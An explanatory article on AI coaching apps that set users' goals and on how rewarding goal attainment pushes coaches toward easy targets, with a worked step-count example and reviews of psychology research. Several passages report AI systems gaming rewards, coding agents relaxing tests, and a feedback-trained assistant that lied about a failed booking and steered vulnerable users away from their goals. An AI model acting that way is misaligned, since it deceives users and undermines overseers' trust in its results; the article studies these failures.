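# AI coaches that set their users' goals and the incentive to choose easily met targets

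## What a goal-setting AI coach does and how it is rewarded

An AI coach is software that helps a person choose goals and work towards them. Researchers and companies have built such coaches for exercise, sleep and New Year's resolutions. The main reason to automate coaching is that human coaches are expensive and there are too few of them.

Many of these systems influence which goals their users set. This creates a problem when a coach is judged by how often its users reach their goals, because it can score well either by helping people do more or by steering them towards goals they would have reached anyway.

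A goal is a stated result with a measure and a date, such as an average of 7,000 steps a day in June. The outcome is what the user actually does, measured without reference to the goal, such as 6,800 steps a day. The baseline is the outcome one would expect without the goal and the coaching, such as 6,000 steps a day. Nobody observes the baseline, so one has to estimate it from the user's past or from a comparison group. In this example, the user missed the goal even though the coaching added 800 steps a day. With a goal of 6,000, the same user could have succeeded without walking any more than before. The attainment rate is the share of goals that users meet, and an attainment reward is any reward that rises with that share. Padding means setting a goal below what the setter believes is achievable and useful, so that the user is more likely to meet it.

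### One turn of the coaching cycle

A coach gathers data about the user, proposes a goal, gets the user's agreement, gives support during the week, measures the result and revises the goal. *Designing an AI Health Coach and Studying its Utility* (Mohan, Venkatakrishnan and Hartzler, 2020) describes a walking coach almost rule by rule. The coach is a smartphone app, NutriWalking, for overweight people who hardly exercise. An earlier version appeared in *On Designing a Social Coach to Promote Regular Aerobic Exercise* (Mohan, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2017), which took from the psychology of goal setting the idea that a goal should be difficult yet attainable.

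The coach starts with a questionnaire about the user's typical week and uses the answers to calculate a weekly exercise volume, which is intensity times minutes per session times sessions per week. Intensity is measured in METs, multiples of the energy a body uses at rest, and ordinary walking counts as 3. Someone who walks for ten minutes three times a week therefore starts at 3 × 10 × 3 = 90. The long-term target is 750, based on the American Heart Association's advice to get 150 minutes of moderate exercise a week.

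For the first week, the coach offers a menu that adds five minutes at a time to the sessions, up to thirty minutes, and asks which option the user feels most comfortable attempting. It then sets every later weekly step equal to the difference between the starting volume and the chosen volume. If our walker picks fifteen-minute sessions (volume 135), each step is 45 and the climb to 750 should take about fifteen weeks. Twenty-minute sessions (volume 180) double the step and halve the time. One person who tried the app in a usability test worried that people might not challenge themselves enough, and an easy first choice does make every later step smaller.

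During the week the app shows a schedule, and every day the user answers "did it", "almost" or "nope". After a success the coach asks how tiring the walk was on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means tired but still able to talk. After a failure it asks why. If the user misses a session, the coach spreads the remaining sessions over the days left in the week.

The coach then revises the goal. A user who completes less than half of the week's goal, or completes more than half but finds it too hard, gets an easier goal, and later goals increase more slowly. For a user who completes at least three quarters with an exertion of 2 or less, later goals increase faster. A user who completes between half and three quarters and reports having been too busy repeats the same goal. The user can refuse any proposed change.

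Mohan and Venkatakrishnan's team asked six physical therapists to rate the goals that the coach set for simulated users under these rules, alongside alternatives that another expert had picked. The therapists did not know that an algorithm was involved. They judged 95 per cent of the coach's goals likely to be completed, against 68 per cent of the alternatives. They rated fewer of the coach's goals difficult (54 per cent against 71) but more of them useful (92 per cent against 74). A coach that sets an easier goal is therefore not necessarily choosing it just because it is easy to meet, since a modest goal may be right for a sedentary person who has often missed weekly goals.

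The evidence on actual walking is weaker. Twenty-one volunteers with diabetes or pre-diabetes and depression used the app for six weeks, without a control group, and fewer of them reported each week. An extra 100 units in the weekly goal went with about 60 extra units of reported exercise. However, Mohan and colleagues computed exercise by multiplying the number of "did it" reports by the intensity and length of the exercise, and the app had no sensor to check either. If "did it" refers to the scheduled walk, raising the goal raises the recorded exercise for anyone who keeps ticking the same box. Recorded exercise is hardly an outcome in the sense defined above, since the goal is part of the measurement.

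### Who chooses the goal

The user, the coach, or both in conversation can choose the goal. When the user chooses alone, the app shows some general advice and an empty plan for the user to fill in. When the coach chooses alone, the app shows a number computed from past behaviour. NutriWalking falls somewhere between the coach choosing alone and a negotiation, because the user picks from the coach's menu and can then turn down the coach's revisions. One participant declined several increases. Another started at 900, the highest volume on offer, failed to reach half of it, and refused when the coach proposed less. Across the study, users who rejected a proposed reduction succeeded much less often than users who accepted one.

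Language models have made conversational coaching practical. Jörke, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) built *GPTCoach*, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that conducts the opening session of Active Choices, an exercise counselling programme from Stanford. The chatbot asks about motives, obstacles and injuries, looks up data from the user's watch or phone, and works out a plan with the user. The team first interviewed twelve health professionals, who were firm that a coach should help clients find their own way and not prescribe, and designed the chatbot to follow that principle. Sixteen people each tried one session.

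GPTCoach stopped at that first conversation. Its successor, Bloom, covers the whole cycle with weekly check-ins. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 54 people to four weeks with either the full app or a version without a language model. Users of the full app settled their weekly plans in chat with a coach called Beebo, while users of the reduced version saw the same exercise guidelines and planned alone from a menu.

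Those who planned with the coach completed 87 per cent of their planned exercise time, compared with 83 per cent for those who planned alone. Both groups walked more than before the study, by about 1,700 steps a day on average, but the increase was some 700 steps smaller in the group with the coach. Both differences are weak evidence, because the researchers did not test the first for significance and the second could easily be chance in a study this small. Still, the choice of measure matters, because a team that judged the coach by completed plans would keep the language model but would have no reason to if it judged by steps.

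Some users also noticed that Beebo was gentle with them. One complained that it "didn't really push me to do anything more", and another felt that it was talking them out of the work. Others liked this, including one who was glad that the coach had suggested staying at three days a week. Much of this gentleness came from Beebo's instructions. Jörke and colleagues prompted Beebo to suggest changes when a plan looked overly ambitious, and to discuss a gentle increase only after a completed week and only for users still below the exercise guidelines. This cautious prompt was enough to produce modest goals without a reward for attainment, so it makes sense to check a coach's prompt before attributing its easy goals to the incentive.

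Google's coach brings a similar arrangement to a mass market. It began in late October 2025 as an optional preview for American subscribers to the paid tier of Fitbit, Google's activity-tracking service. On 23 April 2026 Google announced weekly fitness plans with customised targets and said that users would be able to adjust the targets a week later (Android Central, *Another round of Fitbit AI health coach updates targets customization*). It launched the coach worldwide on 19 May as Google Health Coach, by which time more than 500,000 people had used the preview (Android Authority, *Google Health Coach is officially here to replace generic fitness advice*). In November the coach was still part of the paid subscription, and Persaud's *Don't like Google Health's AI Coach?* (2026) explained how to switch it off.

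In its launch post, Google describes a coach that "helps you identify" weekly targets and then suggests each day what to do, based on the user's readiness and progress and on the weather. Users can change their goals at any time by telling the coach. The post contains no rule for how difficult the coach should make the targets it suggests, and readers would need one to judge them. The option to change goals protects users only if they use it, and many people presumably accept a suggestion that looks reasonable.

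### Where a reward can attach

A reward can reach a coach through its training, through the product team that tunes it, or through the money its vendor receives.

During training, developers have a model produce many responses, score each one, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the score goes up when a user meets a goal, training will favour the kinds of goals users tend to meet, even if nobody intends it.

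A product metric can also push a coach toward easier goals, even without any training. Suppose a team tries two versions of a prompt on two groups of users and keeps the version with the higher attainment rate. If one version happens to propose shorter walks, it is likely to win. After twenty such rounds, the coach may set much lower goals than at the start, although each change looked like an improvement.

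The vendor's payment affects the coach indirectly. A company that earns a bonus for each met goal has a reason to use goal attainment as its product metric, and perhaps as a training signal too. Payment can also depend on the outcome itself, as in the Medicare scheme discussed under "Having someone else fix the goal". A flat subscription does not depend directly on either attainment or outcomes.

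NutriWalking's coach runs on hand-written rules, so it has no training signal. Its developers evaluated it by the therapists' ratings and by reported exercise, and the work was partly funded by research money from Xerox and a Kaiser Permanente institute. The therapists rated whether the user was likely to complete the goal, which is a forecast of attainment, but they also rated the goal's safety, usefulness and difficulty.

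GPTCoach's designers steered GPT-4 with prompts and "did not explore finetuning or preference alignment", so they added no reward to whatever OpenAI had used to train the model. They mainly evaluated the conversation. Trained coders checked whether the chatbot kept to motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws the motivation out of the client, and found 93 per cent of its coded behaviour consistent with the style or neutral. Bloom does have a reward for completed plans, a flower that grows on the phone's lock screen, but that reward goes to the user, and the coach's prompts and model are not adjusted to produce more flowers.

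Much less is public about Google's coach. Patel and Thng (2025) explain in *How we are building the personal health coach* that Google evaluates it for safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation, using more than a million human annotations as well as automatic raters. Winslow and twenty co-authors (2025) developed this framework while building an earlier Fitbit tool that helps people interpret their health data. Judging an explanation of last night's sleep is a different task from judging a target for next week. A rater can see that three short walks are safe and suit a user with a sore knee, but not whether that user would have taken them anyway.

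Patel and Thng add that the evaluation includes the coach's "real-world performance", but they don't define the phrase. It could mean user ratings, continued use, activity or met targets. They don't mention goal attainment as a reward or a metric, so it may or may not be used as one. The subscription costs $9.99 a month, whether or not the user meets any targets. Payment may still depend indirectly on met targets, if people who keep hitting them are happier and renew more often. That is a guess, but a product team could easily test it and act on it.

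None of these coaches is known to be rewarded for met goals. Such rewards are still a concern because goal attainment is a natural thing to measure. It allows a client who wants to run five kilometres to be compared with one who wants to finish a thesis, and it seems to be the purpose of coaching.

Researchers have used goal attainment to evaluate the chatbot coach Vici. *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022) compares two ten-month randomised trials. In the first, from October 2017 to July 2018, human coaches worked with one group while a control group had no coach. The second, from November 2019 to August 2020, tested Vici with different participants and its own control group. Both trials measured goal attainment with the same instruments. Clients of the human coaches and users of Vici both gained significantly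 more than their controls, and by the end Vici had done as well as the human coaches.

The comparison with the controls is stronger than the comparison between human coaches and the chatbot, because nobody was randomly assigned to one or the other and the chatbot trial ran into the first months of the pandemic. A further problem is the use of goal attainment as the measure. Terblanche and colleagues describe coaching as a process in which clients set goals with a coach's help and later change either the plan or the goal. Randomisation makes the groups alike at the start, but it cannot keep their goals equally hard for ten months. If coaching leads people to lower their goals to a realistic level, attainment rises just as it would if they had achieved more. That need not be a fault in the coaching, but it makes a trial's results harder to interpret unless the outcomes are recorded as well.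 Once a vendor starts tuning the next version of a chatbot to raise attainment, it also creates an incentive to steer users towards easier goals.

The incentive can also favor targets that are too hard. Some insurers and employers pay people for meeting activity targets. Suppose the company that pays also runs the coach that sets the target, and pays five dollars for each week the user meets it. The company then saves money by setting targets slightly out of reach. This incentive is limited, because users who never get paid will leave, and an insurer may gain more from healthier customers than it loses in payments. Even so, a user of such a coach has more reason to worry about goals that are too hard than about goals that are too easy.

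## Why a reward for goals met favours easy goals

An AI coach that is rewarded when users meet their goals can increase its reward by helping them do more or by setting easier goals. Simple algebra shows that setting easier goals usually increases the reward more.

Call the goal g and the day's outcome y. The coach picks g, the user then produces y, and the reward is the probability that y is at least g. Raising g may spur the user on, which raises y. It also raises the bar that y has to clear. Write m(g) for the average outcome under goal g, and suppose that the scatter of individual days around this average is the same whatever the goal. Then the reward depends only on the gap m(g) − g, and it falls as g rises whenever the bar rises faster than the average. For a bell-shaped (normal) scatter with standard deviation σ the reward is

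P(y ≥ g) = Φ((m(g) − g) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The slope of this expression has the same sign as m′(g) − 1, where m′(g) is the number of steps the average gains for each step added to the goal.

A coach that raises the goal by 1,000 steps earns more reward only if the user responds by walking more than 1,000 extra steps. Few people do. In Mohan and colleagues' walking study, a 100-unit increase in the goal was associated with only about 60 more units of reported exercise.

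### A worked example

A hypothetical user walks 5,000 steps a day on average, and her daily totals follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1,500. A goal between 5,000 and 8,000 raises her average by half the gap between the goal and 5,000. A goal below 5,000 changes nothing. If the goal is above 8,000, she gives up and goes back to 5,000.

| Goal (steps a day) | Days on which she meets it | Her average (steps a day) |
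|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 91% | 5,000 |
| 4,000 | 75% | 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| 6,000 | 37% | 5,500 |
| 7,000 | 25% | 6,000 |
| 8,000 | 16% | 6,500 |

Of these goals, 3,000 steps earns the coach the most reward but leaves her no better off than if she had no coach. The goal of 8,000 earns the coach the least, although it adds 1,500 steps a day. The reward would favour goals even lower than 3,000, since she would meet a goal of 1,000 on more than 99 per cent of days. Real coaches presumably avoid such a low goal because users would find it ridiculous, so a padded goal is more likely to be 4,500 than 1,000.

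If the reward is reversed, the coach sets goals that are too hard. The insurer in the last section saves money when users miss their targets, so it would prefer a goal of 9,000, which the user reaches on fewer than one day in two hundred because she has given up.

Many real walkers check the counter in the evening and go round the block if they are close to the goal. Suppose she does so whenever she is within 500 steps. Attainment then rises for every goal, to 95 per cent for 3,000 steps, 50 per cent for 6,000 and 25 per cent for 8,000, but the easiest goal still earns the most. Scoring weekly averages strengthens the incentive to set easy goals, because averaging evens out good and bad days. If her days are independent, cutting the goal from 6,000 to 4,000 raises attainment from 19 to 96 per cent, compared with 37 to 75 per cent for daily goals.

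The example leaves out any good that an easy goal might do, such as keeping a beginner from quitting.

### Easy goals without anyone intending them

One simple way to train a coach is to let it hold many conversations, keep the ones that ended in a met goal, and train it further on those. Suppose a coach starts by proposing 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 steps equally often to users like the one above. They meet these goals on 50, 37 and 25 per cent of days, so the successful conversations contain twice as many goals of 5,000 as of 7,000. If the retrained coach proposes goals in the new proportions and the developers repeat the cycle, after five rounds 80 per cent of its proposals are for 5,000 steps and 3 per cent for 7,000. Padding, as defined earlier, involves a belief that the user could do more, but this coach can end up proposing the same goals as a padder without that belief and without anyone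 instructing it to prefer easy goals.

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error towards whatever earns reward, has often produced results like this. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many of them about shortcuts to a reward. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that earned points for hitting targets never finished the race. It circled a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20 per cent higher than human players. In a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters, because the score rewarded kills and agents reached the real objective too rarely to learn from it. Dharna and colleagues point out that these agents did not know that anyone disapproved of their behaviour.

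The step-count example can also illustrate A/B testing, in which the product team compares two prompts on two groups of users. Suppose the only difference is that one prompt leads the coach to propose 6,000 steps and the other 5,500. Our user meets the first goal on 37 per cent of days and the second on 43 per cent. A thousand user-days in each group would normally be enough to show the difference, and the team would adopt the second prompt. Each user would then walk 250 fewer steps a day, which the team could see just as clearly in the same data if it checked.

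Automatic search over prompts is quicker still. Dharna and colleagues describe Rainbow Teaming, which searched for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers and used a second model to score the results. The search found prompts so strange that the scoring model rated safe answers as unsafe, and it filled its collection with prompts that did not work. The researchers then switched to a judge that compared answers with each other, which was harder to fool. A search for the coaching prompts that produce the most met goals could favour easy goals without any scoring error, because an easy goal that the user meets counts as a success.

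### The forms padding takes

Lowering the target number is the simplest way to pad a goal and the easiest to notice. A coach can also extend the deadline. If our user walks as usual, she reaches 30,000 steps between Monday and Friday in about 7 per cent of weeks, and between Monday and Sunday in about 90 per cent. Moving the deadline from Friday to Sunday therefore makes her very likely to meet the goal, even though the target on her screen is still 30,000.

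The coach can also choose an easier measure. With a daily goal of 8,000 steps, our user succeeds on 16 per cent of days. If she walks just as much but the goal is to reach 8,000 on at least one day of the week, she succeeds in about 70 per cent of weeks. The coach could even replace the step count with "went for a walk", or the sensor with the user's own report. Coding agents, which write programs and check them with tests, are a close parallel. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, lists behaviours to watch for, including relaxing an existing test and presenting a new test that cannot fail as proof that the code works.

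A measure can also be too easy because it records a step on the way to the result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge that had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Its reward function, learned from people's judgements, gave credit for getting close, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Similarly, a coach that sets the goal "plan your walks" could get credit for a met goal every week while the user makes plans but doesn't walk.

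Some goals are nearly met when the coach proposes them. A coach that reads the user's watch can see on Saturday evening that she has walked 28,000 steps since Monday, and suggest 30,000 for the week. A coach can also wait until a miss looks likely and then reduce the goal. If the system keeps only the latest version, the record shows a success. A reduction isn't by itself evidence of padding, since NutriWalking's coach also lowered goals for people who were struggling. It matters more when the reduction takes effect and whether the record still shows the miss. If the coach lowers only next week's goal, this week's miss stays on record.

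A coach can also describe an easy goal as ambitious. Dharna and colleagues report on ACES, a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. In one test, the first model wrote simple puzzles with comments that described them as needing advanced skills, and the second model copied those descriptions into its labels. The researchers solved this by hiding the comments from the labelling model. Anyone rating the difficulty of a coach's goals should probably see each goal and the user's history, but not the coach's description of how ambitious the goal is.

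### Agents that can influence their own reward

Theorists have studied the more general problem of an agent that can affect the standard by which it is scored. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that learn what they are supposed to achieve while acting on it. The paper calls such a learning process riggable if the agent's choices can push it, on average, towards a standard that is easier to satisfy. In its example, a child will take up whatever career a parent recommends, and banking is worth 10 points and medicine 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child does best by asking the mother.

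In another simulation, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Asking either one would have settled which career was right and left the agent with at most 1 point. If it asked neither, the scoring treated both careers as equally likely to be right, so the agent learned to avoid its parents and go straight for the money, for a nominal 4.9 points. The same behaviour scored −0.1 when judged by the goal of becoming a doctor. A coach could do much the same by never asking what the user hopes to achieve, if a vague goal is easier to meet than the one she would have named.

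Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on something the agent can't influence. An agent can't tamper with a reward that someone wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago, but it can write its own if the reward is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour. It is also safe to use what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on. For a coach, this would be the goal the user would have set alone, which somebody would have to estimate. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, the agent will almost certainly be able to rig it. That is awkward for coaching, because users want to be able to change their goals midway, and Google's coach lets them.

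*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extended the problem to people whose wishes change. The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning has states of the world, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one reward function. The paper adds a set of possible states of mind, written θ. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the world. A designer must then choose which θ to use for scoring. A natural choice is the person's current θ at each moment, so that the agent maximises the sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over time, where s is the state of the world, a the action and t the moment. This rewards the agent for moving the person to a θ that is easier to please. In the paper's example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them. Doing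 so the first time scores −100 but turns Bob into a believer, and each later time scores 100. Over three or more steps, the system gets more reward by converting him than by leaving him as he is.

A coach rewarded for goals met fits this scheme if θ stands for the user's current goal, which the coach can change. R_θ is then 1 when the user reaches θ and 0 when she doesn't. The coach's case is in one way worse than Bob's, because lowering a goal raises the coach's reward the same day, with no initial loss. Training the coach to maximise only near-term reward therefore doesn't remove the incentive. A longer horizon helps only if easy goals eventually reduce the coach's reward. Bored users might leave, but an attainment rate counts only the goals of remaining users, so it need not fall when others leave.

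The coach's case is easier in another way, because in the step-count example the coach should make the same choice whichever possible goal is used as the standard. The user walks at least 6,000 steps on 25 per cent of days when her goal is 3,000 and on 63 per cent when it is 8,000, and any other fixed bar ranks the two goals in the same order. Carroll and colleagues call a situation unambiguous when one policy is best by every standard, and they note that even then, scoring by the current standard can favour a different policy. So one can object to padding without deciding which of a person's changing wishes should count, at least if one ignores the effort of walking.

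That harder question also arises when the coach changes what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better. Its training rewarded her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than reminding her about vegetables. She ends up eating badly and is truly content. A fitness coach could likewise persuade a user that 4,000 steps is plenty for someone with a desk job. The user would then agree with the goal, so a survey asking users whether they endorse their goals would not reveal the problem.

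Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an agent could have in such situations and find a flaw in each. Scoring the agent by the person's original wishes can lock her into them after she has good reason to change her mind. It also fails to protect her if the coach helped form those wishes in the first conversation. Scoring by the wishes she would have developed without the coach gives up on improving them, which is a large part of what people want from a coach. The most cautious objective requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing when judged from every possible state of mind, and in some of their examples only doing nothing meets that requirement.

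Later work accepts this diagnosis and broadens it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly while interacting with a system, so a system that satisfies those preferences may have respected the user's agency or may have shaped what she came to want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends Carroll and colleagues' work from a single user to populations whose values drift.

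### What trained systems have done

The evidence that trained systems choose easier goals for themselves comes from laboratory systems, not deployed coaches. The coaches in the previous section are not known to be rewarded for met goals, so they provide little evidence about whether such a reward leads coaches to set easier ones.

A training score can rise while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a language model learned to answer medical questions using rewards from another model, which checked each answer against a list of criteria. The trained model covered more of those criteria, but the appropriateness of its answers fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were kept out of training. A judge that saw no checklist also preferred the untrained model. The study did not test goal-setting, but developers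 who score a health coach with a checklist should expect the same risk.

Dharna and colleagues describe a case in which the system itself set the difficulty. In PAIRED, one agent designs tasks for two others and earns more the further the first outscores the second. When the researchers tried it on a simulated robot, the designer appeared to tell the two agents apart, making the task easier for the first and harder for the second. The researchers never fully worked out how it did this. A coach has even less reason to set hard tasks, because it gains only from success, whereas this designer also gained from the second agent's failure. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) explains that builders of such task generators now look for a reward that favours tasks that are neither trivial nor unsolvable.

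The closest evidence involves an assistant that talked users out of their goals. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user wants to book a trip but the booking tool returns an error, which the user can learn about only from the assistant. Admitting the error tended to bring bad ratings, and the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York given the weather.

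This assistant couldn't deliver what the user wanted, so it tried to change that. This closely resembles padding, except that the assistant was rewarded for the user's approval and not for a met goal. The users were simulated, the booking conversations lasted two turns, and Williams and colleagues had chosen settings in which they expected problems. The result shows that ordinary training can produce the behaviour, but not how often it would appear with real users.

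Two of the researchers' other findings matter for inspecting coaches. In a therapy setting where only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with the rest, so its average behaviour across all users could look fine. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. A coach that persuades a user to lower a target from 6,000 steps to 4,000 could give the same kind of reason, and for some users it would be correct.

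## How hard a goal should be for the user

To judge whether a goal is too easy, we need some idea of how hard it should be. Psychologists have defended two answers. One is that people do more when they aim higher, so a coach should set goals that are hard to reach. The other is that beginners need early successes, and that what they mostly learn from hard goals is that they fail.

### The case for hard goals

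The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham built goal-setting theory on several decades of experiments. Its central claim is that specific, hard goals lead to better performance than easy goals or vague ones such as "do your best". In one of the best-known field studies, from 1975, loggers who had been filling their trucks to about 60 per cent of the legal weight received a goal of 94 per cent. Within a few months they were filling them to about 90 per cent.

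In a 2002 review, Locke and Latham reported that people with hard goals outperformed those with easy ones by 0.52 to 0.82 standard deviations, and those told to "do your best" by 0.42 to 0.80. With an effect of 0.5, the average person with a hard goal does better than about 69 per cent of people with an easy one. Hard goals work better because people use a goal to decide what to attend to and when they can stop. Someone who has set herself a goal of 8,000 steps isn't satisfied at 6,000, so she carries on, and she may look for new ways to fit in a walk.

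The theory applies only if the person is committed to the goal, is able to reach it, and gets feedback on how she is doing. If the goal is beyond her ability, or she gives up on it, the advantage disappears. A step counter provides the feedback. The other two conditions are harder for a coach to meet, because many users are unfit or ill and their commitment has to last for months. *Adaptive goal setting and financial incentives* (Adams, Hurley and colleagues, 2017) cites a pooled analysis which found that setting any exercise goal, compared with setting none, had an effect of 0.55 standard deviations. That is encouraging for coaching in general, but a designer can't use it to decide how hard the goals should be.

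A Dutch study comes closer, because it began with a goal that was plainly too easy for many users. The health app SamenGezond gives every user a default goal of 2,000 steps a day, five days a week. In *Effectiveness of Step Goal Personalization Strategies on Physical Activity* (2026), Liu, Bijmolt and colleagues followed 230 users who replaced the default with a goal of their own and 236 who let an algorithm choose one. Before the change, these users already walked about 7,000 steps a day and met the default on about six days a week. A coach rewarded for how often users met their goals would have scored almost perfectly with that default.

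Over the next four weeks, users who set their own goals gained 3,793 steps a week compared with similar users who kept the default. Those who used the algorithm gained 4,315. Some of these gains probably had nothing to do with the goals. The app had emailed users to ask whether they liked their default, and the 933 who said it was all right also gained 1,759 steps a week without a new goal. Subtracting their gain leaves roughly 300 to 370 steps a day. Users also chose their own groups, and those who asked for a new goal may have been about to walk more anyway.

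### The case for small steps

*Cultivating Competence, Self-Efficacy, and Intrinsic Interest Through Proximal Self-Motivation* (Bandura and Schunk, 1981) reports the classic experiment on small steps. Children who were far behind in arithmetic, and disliked it, worked through subtraction exercises on their own over seven sessions. Some aimed to finish six pages each session, some aimed to finish 42 pages by the end, and some had no goal. The children with the six-page goal learned quickly and ended up more confident and more interested in arithmetic. The 42-page goal had no detectable effect. Bandura calls this kind of confidence self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can do a particular thing. Success increases self-efficacy, and people who have it try harder.

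However, six pages in each of seven sessions comes to 42 pages, so the near goals required as much work in total as the distant one. The experiment is evidence for dividing a task into parts, which a coach can do without reducing the total. In *Motivational Goal Bracketing*, Nafziger and Koch describe an online experiment with paid work in which people who set daily goals aimed higher over the week, and worked more, than people who set a single weekly goal.

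Therapists who treat depression with behavioural activation work with the patient to schedule small activities, such as a ten-minute walk or a phone call. The patient has withdrawn from most activities, and waiting until she feels like doing something hasn't worked, so they start with activity on the theory that her mood will follow. A ten-minute walk would be a trivial goal for most people, but it may take all this patient's effort. Giving her a tiny goal is therefore compatible with goal-setting theory. How hard a goal is depends on the person and the week as well as the size of the target.

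The other half of the argument is that missed goals discourage people. Andrieş and Walker (2022), in *When the message hurts*, ran a field experiment in Romania in which some people received text messages that reminded them to save or told them about their peers' savings goals. Among people who received no messages, those who had set a goal saved more than those who had not. The messages reduced saving among people with goals, particularly those with high ones. Andrieş and Walker suggest that the messages kept drawing attention to unrealistic goals. If they are right, coaches have a problem, because much of their work is reminding people of their goals.

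Near misses may be especially discouraging, because an app that recognises only success or failure treats 9,500 steps out of 10,000 as a failure. *Good Enough!* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a coach that keeps the goal unchanged but accepts results within a margin just below it. In a ten-day trial with 54 people, the margin eased bad feelings, and most participants said they still aimed for the original goal. There was no significant difference in walking, though a trial this small could easily miss one. The coach judged separately whether users met the goal and whether they came within the margin. Designers who copy this should keep the two judgements separate, because if "good enough" counts as a met goal, widening the margin becomes another way to make targets easy to meet.

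### What happens over several months

The two views disagree most about what happens over time. A hard goal should get people to do more at first, while a reachable one should keep them going. Adams and colleagues found roughly this pattern in a 110-day trial that randomly assigned 96 inactive, overweight adults to either a fixed goal of 10,000 steps a day or an adaptive goal.

The adaptive rule ranks the person's last nine days by step count and sets the next day's goal at the 60th percentile, which is the sixth-lowest day. In one example, the nine days ranged from 1,250 to 10,103 steps and the sixth-lowest was 5,890, which was rounded up to a goal of 5,900. The fixed-goal group at first increased its walking by 2,630 steps a day and the adaptive group by 2,149, a difference that could be due to chance. Walking then declined in both groups, by about 18 steps each day with the fixed goal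 and 8 with the adaptive one. By the last day, the adaptive group was 1,030 steps ahead.

Adams and colleagues conclude that adaptive goals did better, but that conclusion depends on giving more weight to the end of the trial. Averaged over the four months, the groups walked about the same amount, 9,836 steps a day with the fixed goal and 9,695 with the adaptive one. The case for adaptive goals therefore depends on the groups' step counts continuing to decline at different rates after day 110.

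A longer trial from the same research programme gives some reason to think it would. *Adaptive Goals and Reinforcement Timing to Increase Physical Activity in Adults* (2022) followed 512 people for a year. The fixed goal was 30 minutes of moderate or vigorous activity on at least five days a week, and the adaptive goal again used the 60th percentile. The odds that a person did at least one short bout of such activity on a given day rose 2.34-fold with adaptive goals and 1.66-fold with fixed ones. *The moderating impact of neighborhood walkability on mHealth interventions* (McEntee, Hurley and colleagues, 2023) found that adaptive goals helped most in neighbourhoods that were hard to walk in. That fits the second view, since a fixed goal is presumably harder to meet there.

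Someone whose walking stays the same will meet a 60th-percentile goal on only about 40 per cent of days, but a 30th-percentile goal on about 70 per cent. A team that tuned this rule for attainment would therefore abandon the 60th percentile, the setting that worked in the trials. Adams and colleagues' trial did reward attainment. Half the participants earned an immediate dollar for each goal they met, and they increased their walking by 746 steps a day more than people who received delayed payments for taking part. But the reward went to the users and a formula set their goals, so nobody could collect it by proposing an easier goal.

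Research on saving suggests that moderate goals work best. Jake An, Andre Bonfrer and Christine Eckert studied an Australian investment app in which users could set a savings goal and a weekly target. Users whose weekly target was 15 per cent of their income invested the most over the next twelve months, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2026). For someone earning 75,000 Australian dollars a year, that is 216 dollars a week. UTS Business School adds that very easy goals changed little and that people with highly ambitious goals often became less engaged over time. In an earlier version of the study, which Bonfrer summarises in *Motivating Consumers via Goal Enabling Technology*, the goal feature raised saving on average but had no effect or a harmful one on a quarter of customers.

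The users in this study picked their own targets, and although the researchers corrected for self-selection, people who choose 15 per cent may differ from others in ways that no correction captures. *Goal Setting and Saving in the FinTech Era* (Gargano and Rossi, 2020) has a stronger design, because another savings app had randomly picked which users could set goals. Those users saved more, which supports offering goals but not any particular difficulty. Saving 15 per cent of income may also be easy for someone who owns a house outright and impossible for a tenant on the same salary.

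People trying to lose weight routinely aim to lose far more than they are likely to. Guidelines recommend losing 5 to 10 per cent of body weight, but *The Association Between Goal Setting and Weight Loss* cites studies in which people aimed for 22 to 34 per cent. Such unrealistic goals do not seem to discourage everyone. *Setting targets leads to greater long-term weight losses* (Avery, Langley-Evans and colleagues, 2016) found that members of a commercial slimming organisation who set targets lost more weight, and that those with "unrealistic" targets lost even more.

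The analysis covers only the 35,380 new members whose weight was on record twelve months after joining, so it probably leaves out anyone who quit in the third month because of an ambitious target. Members who set four or more targets lost the most weight, but people who lose weight quickly also have more occasions to set new targets.

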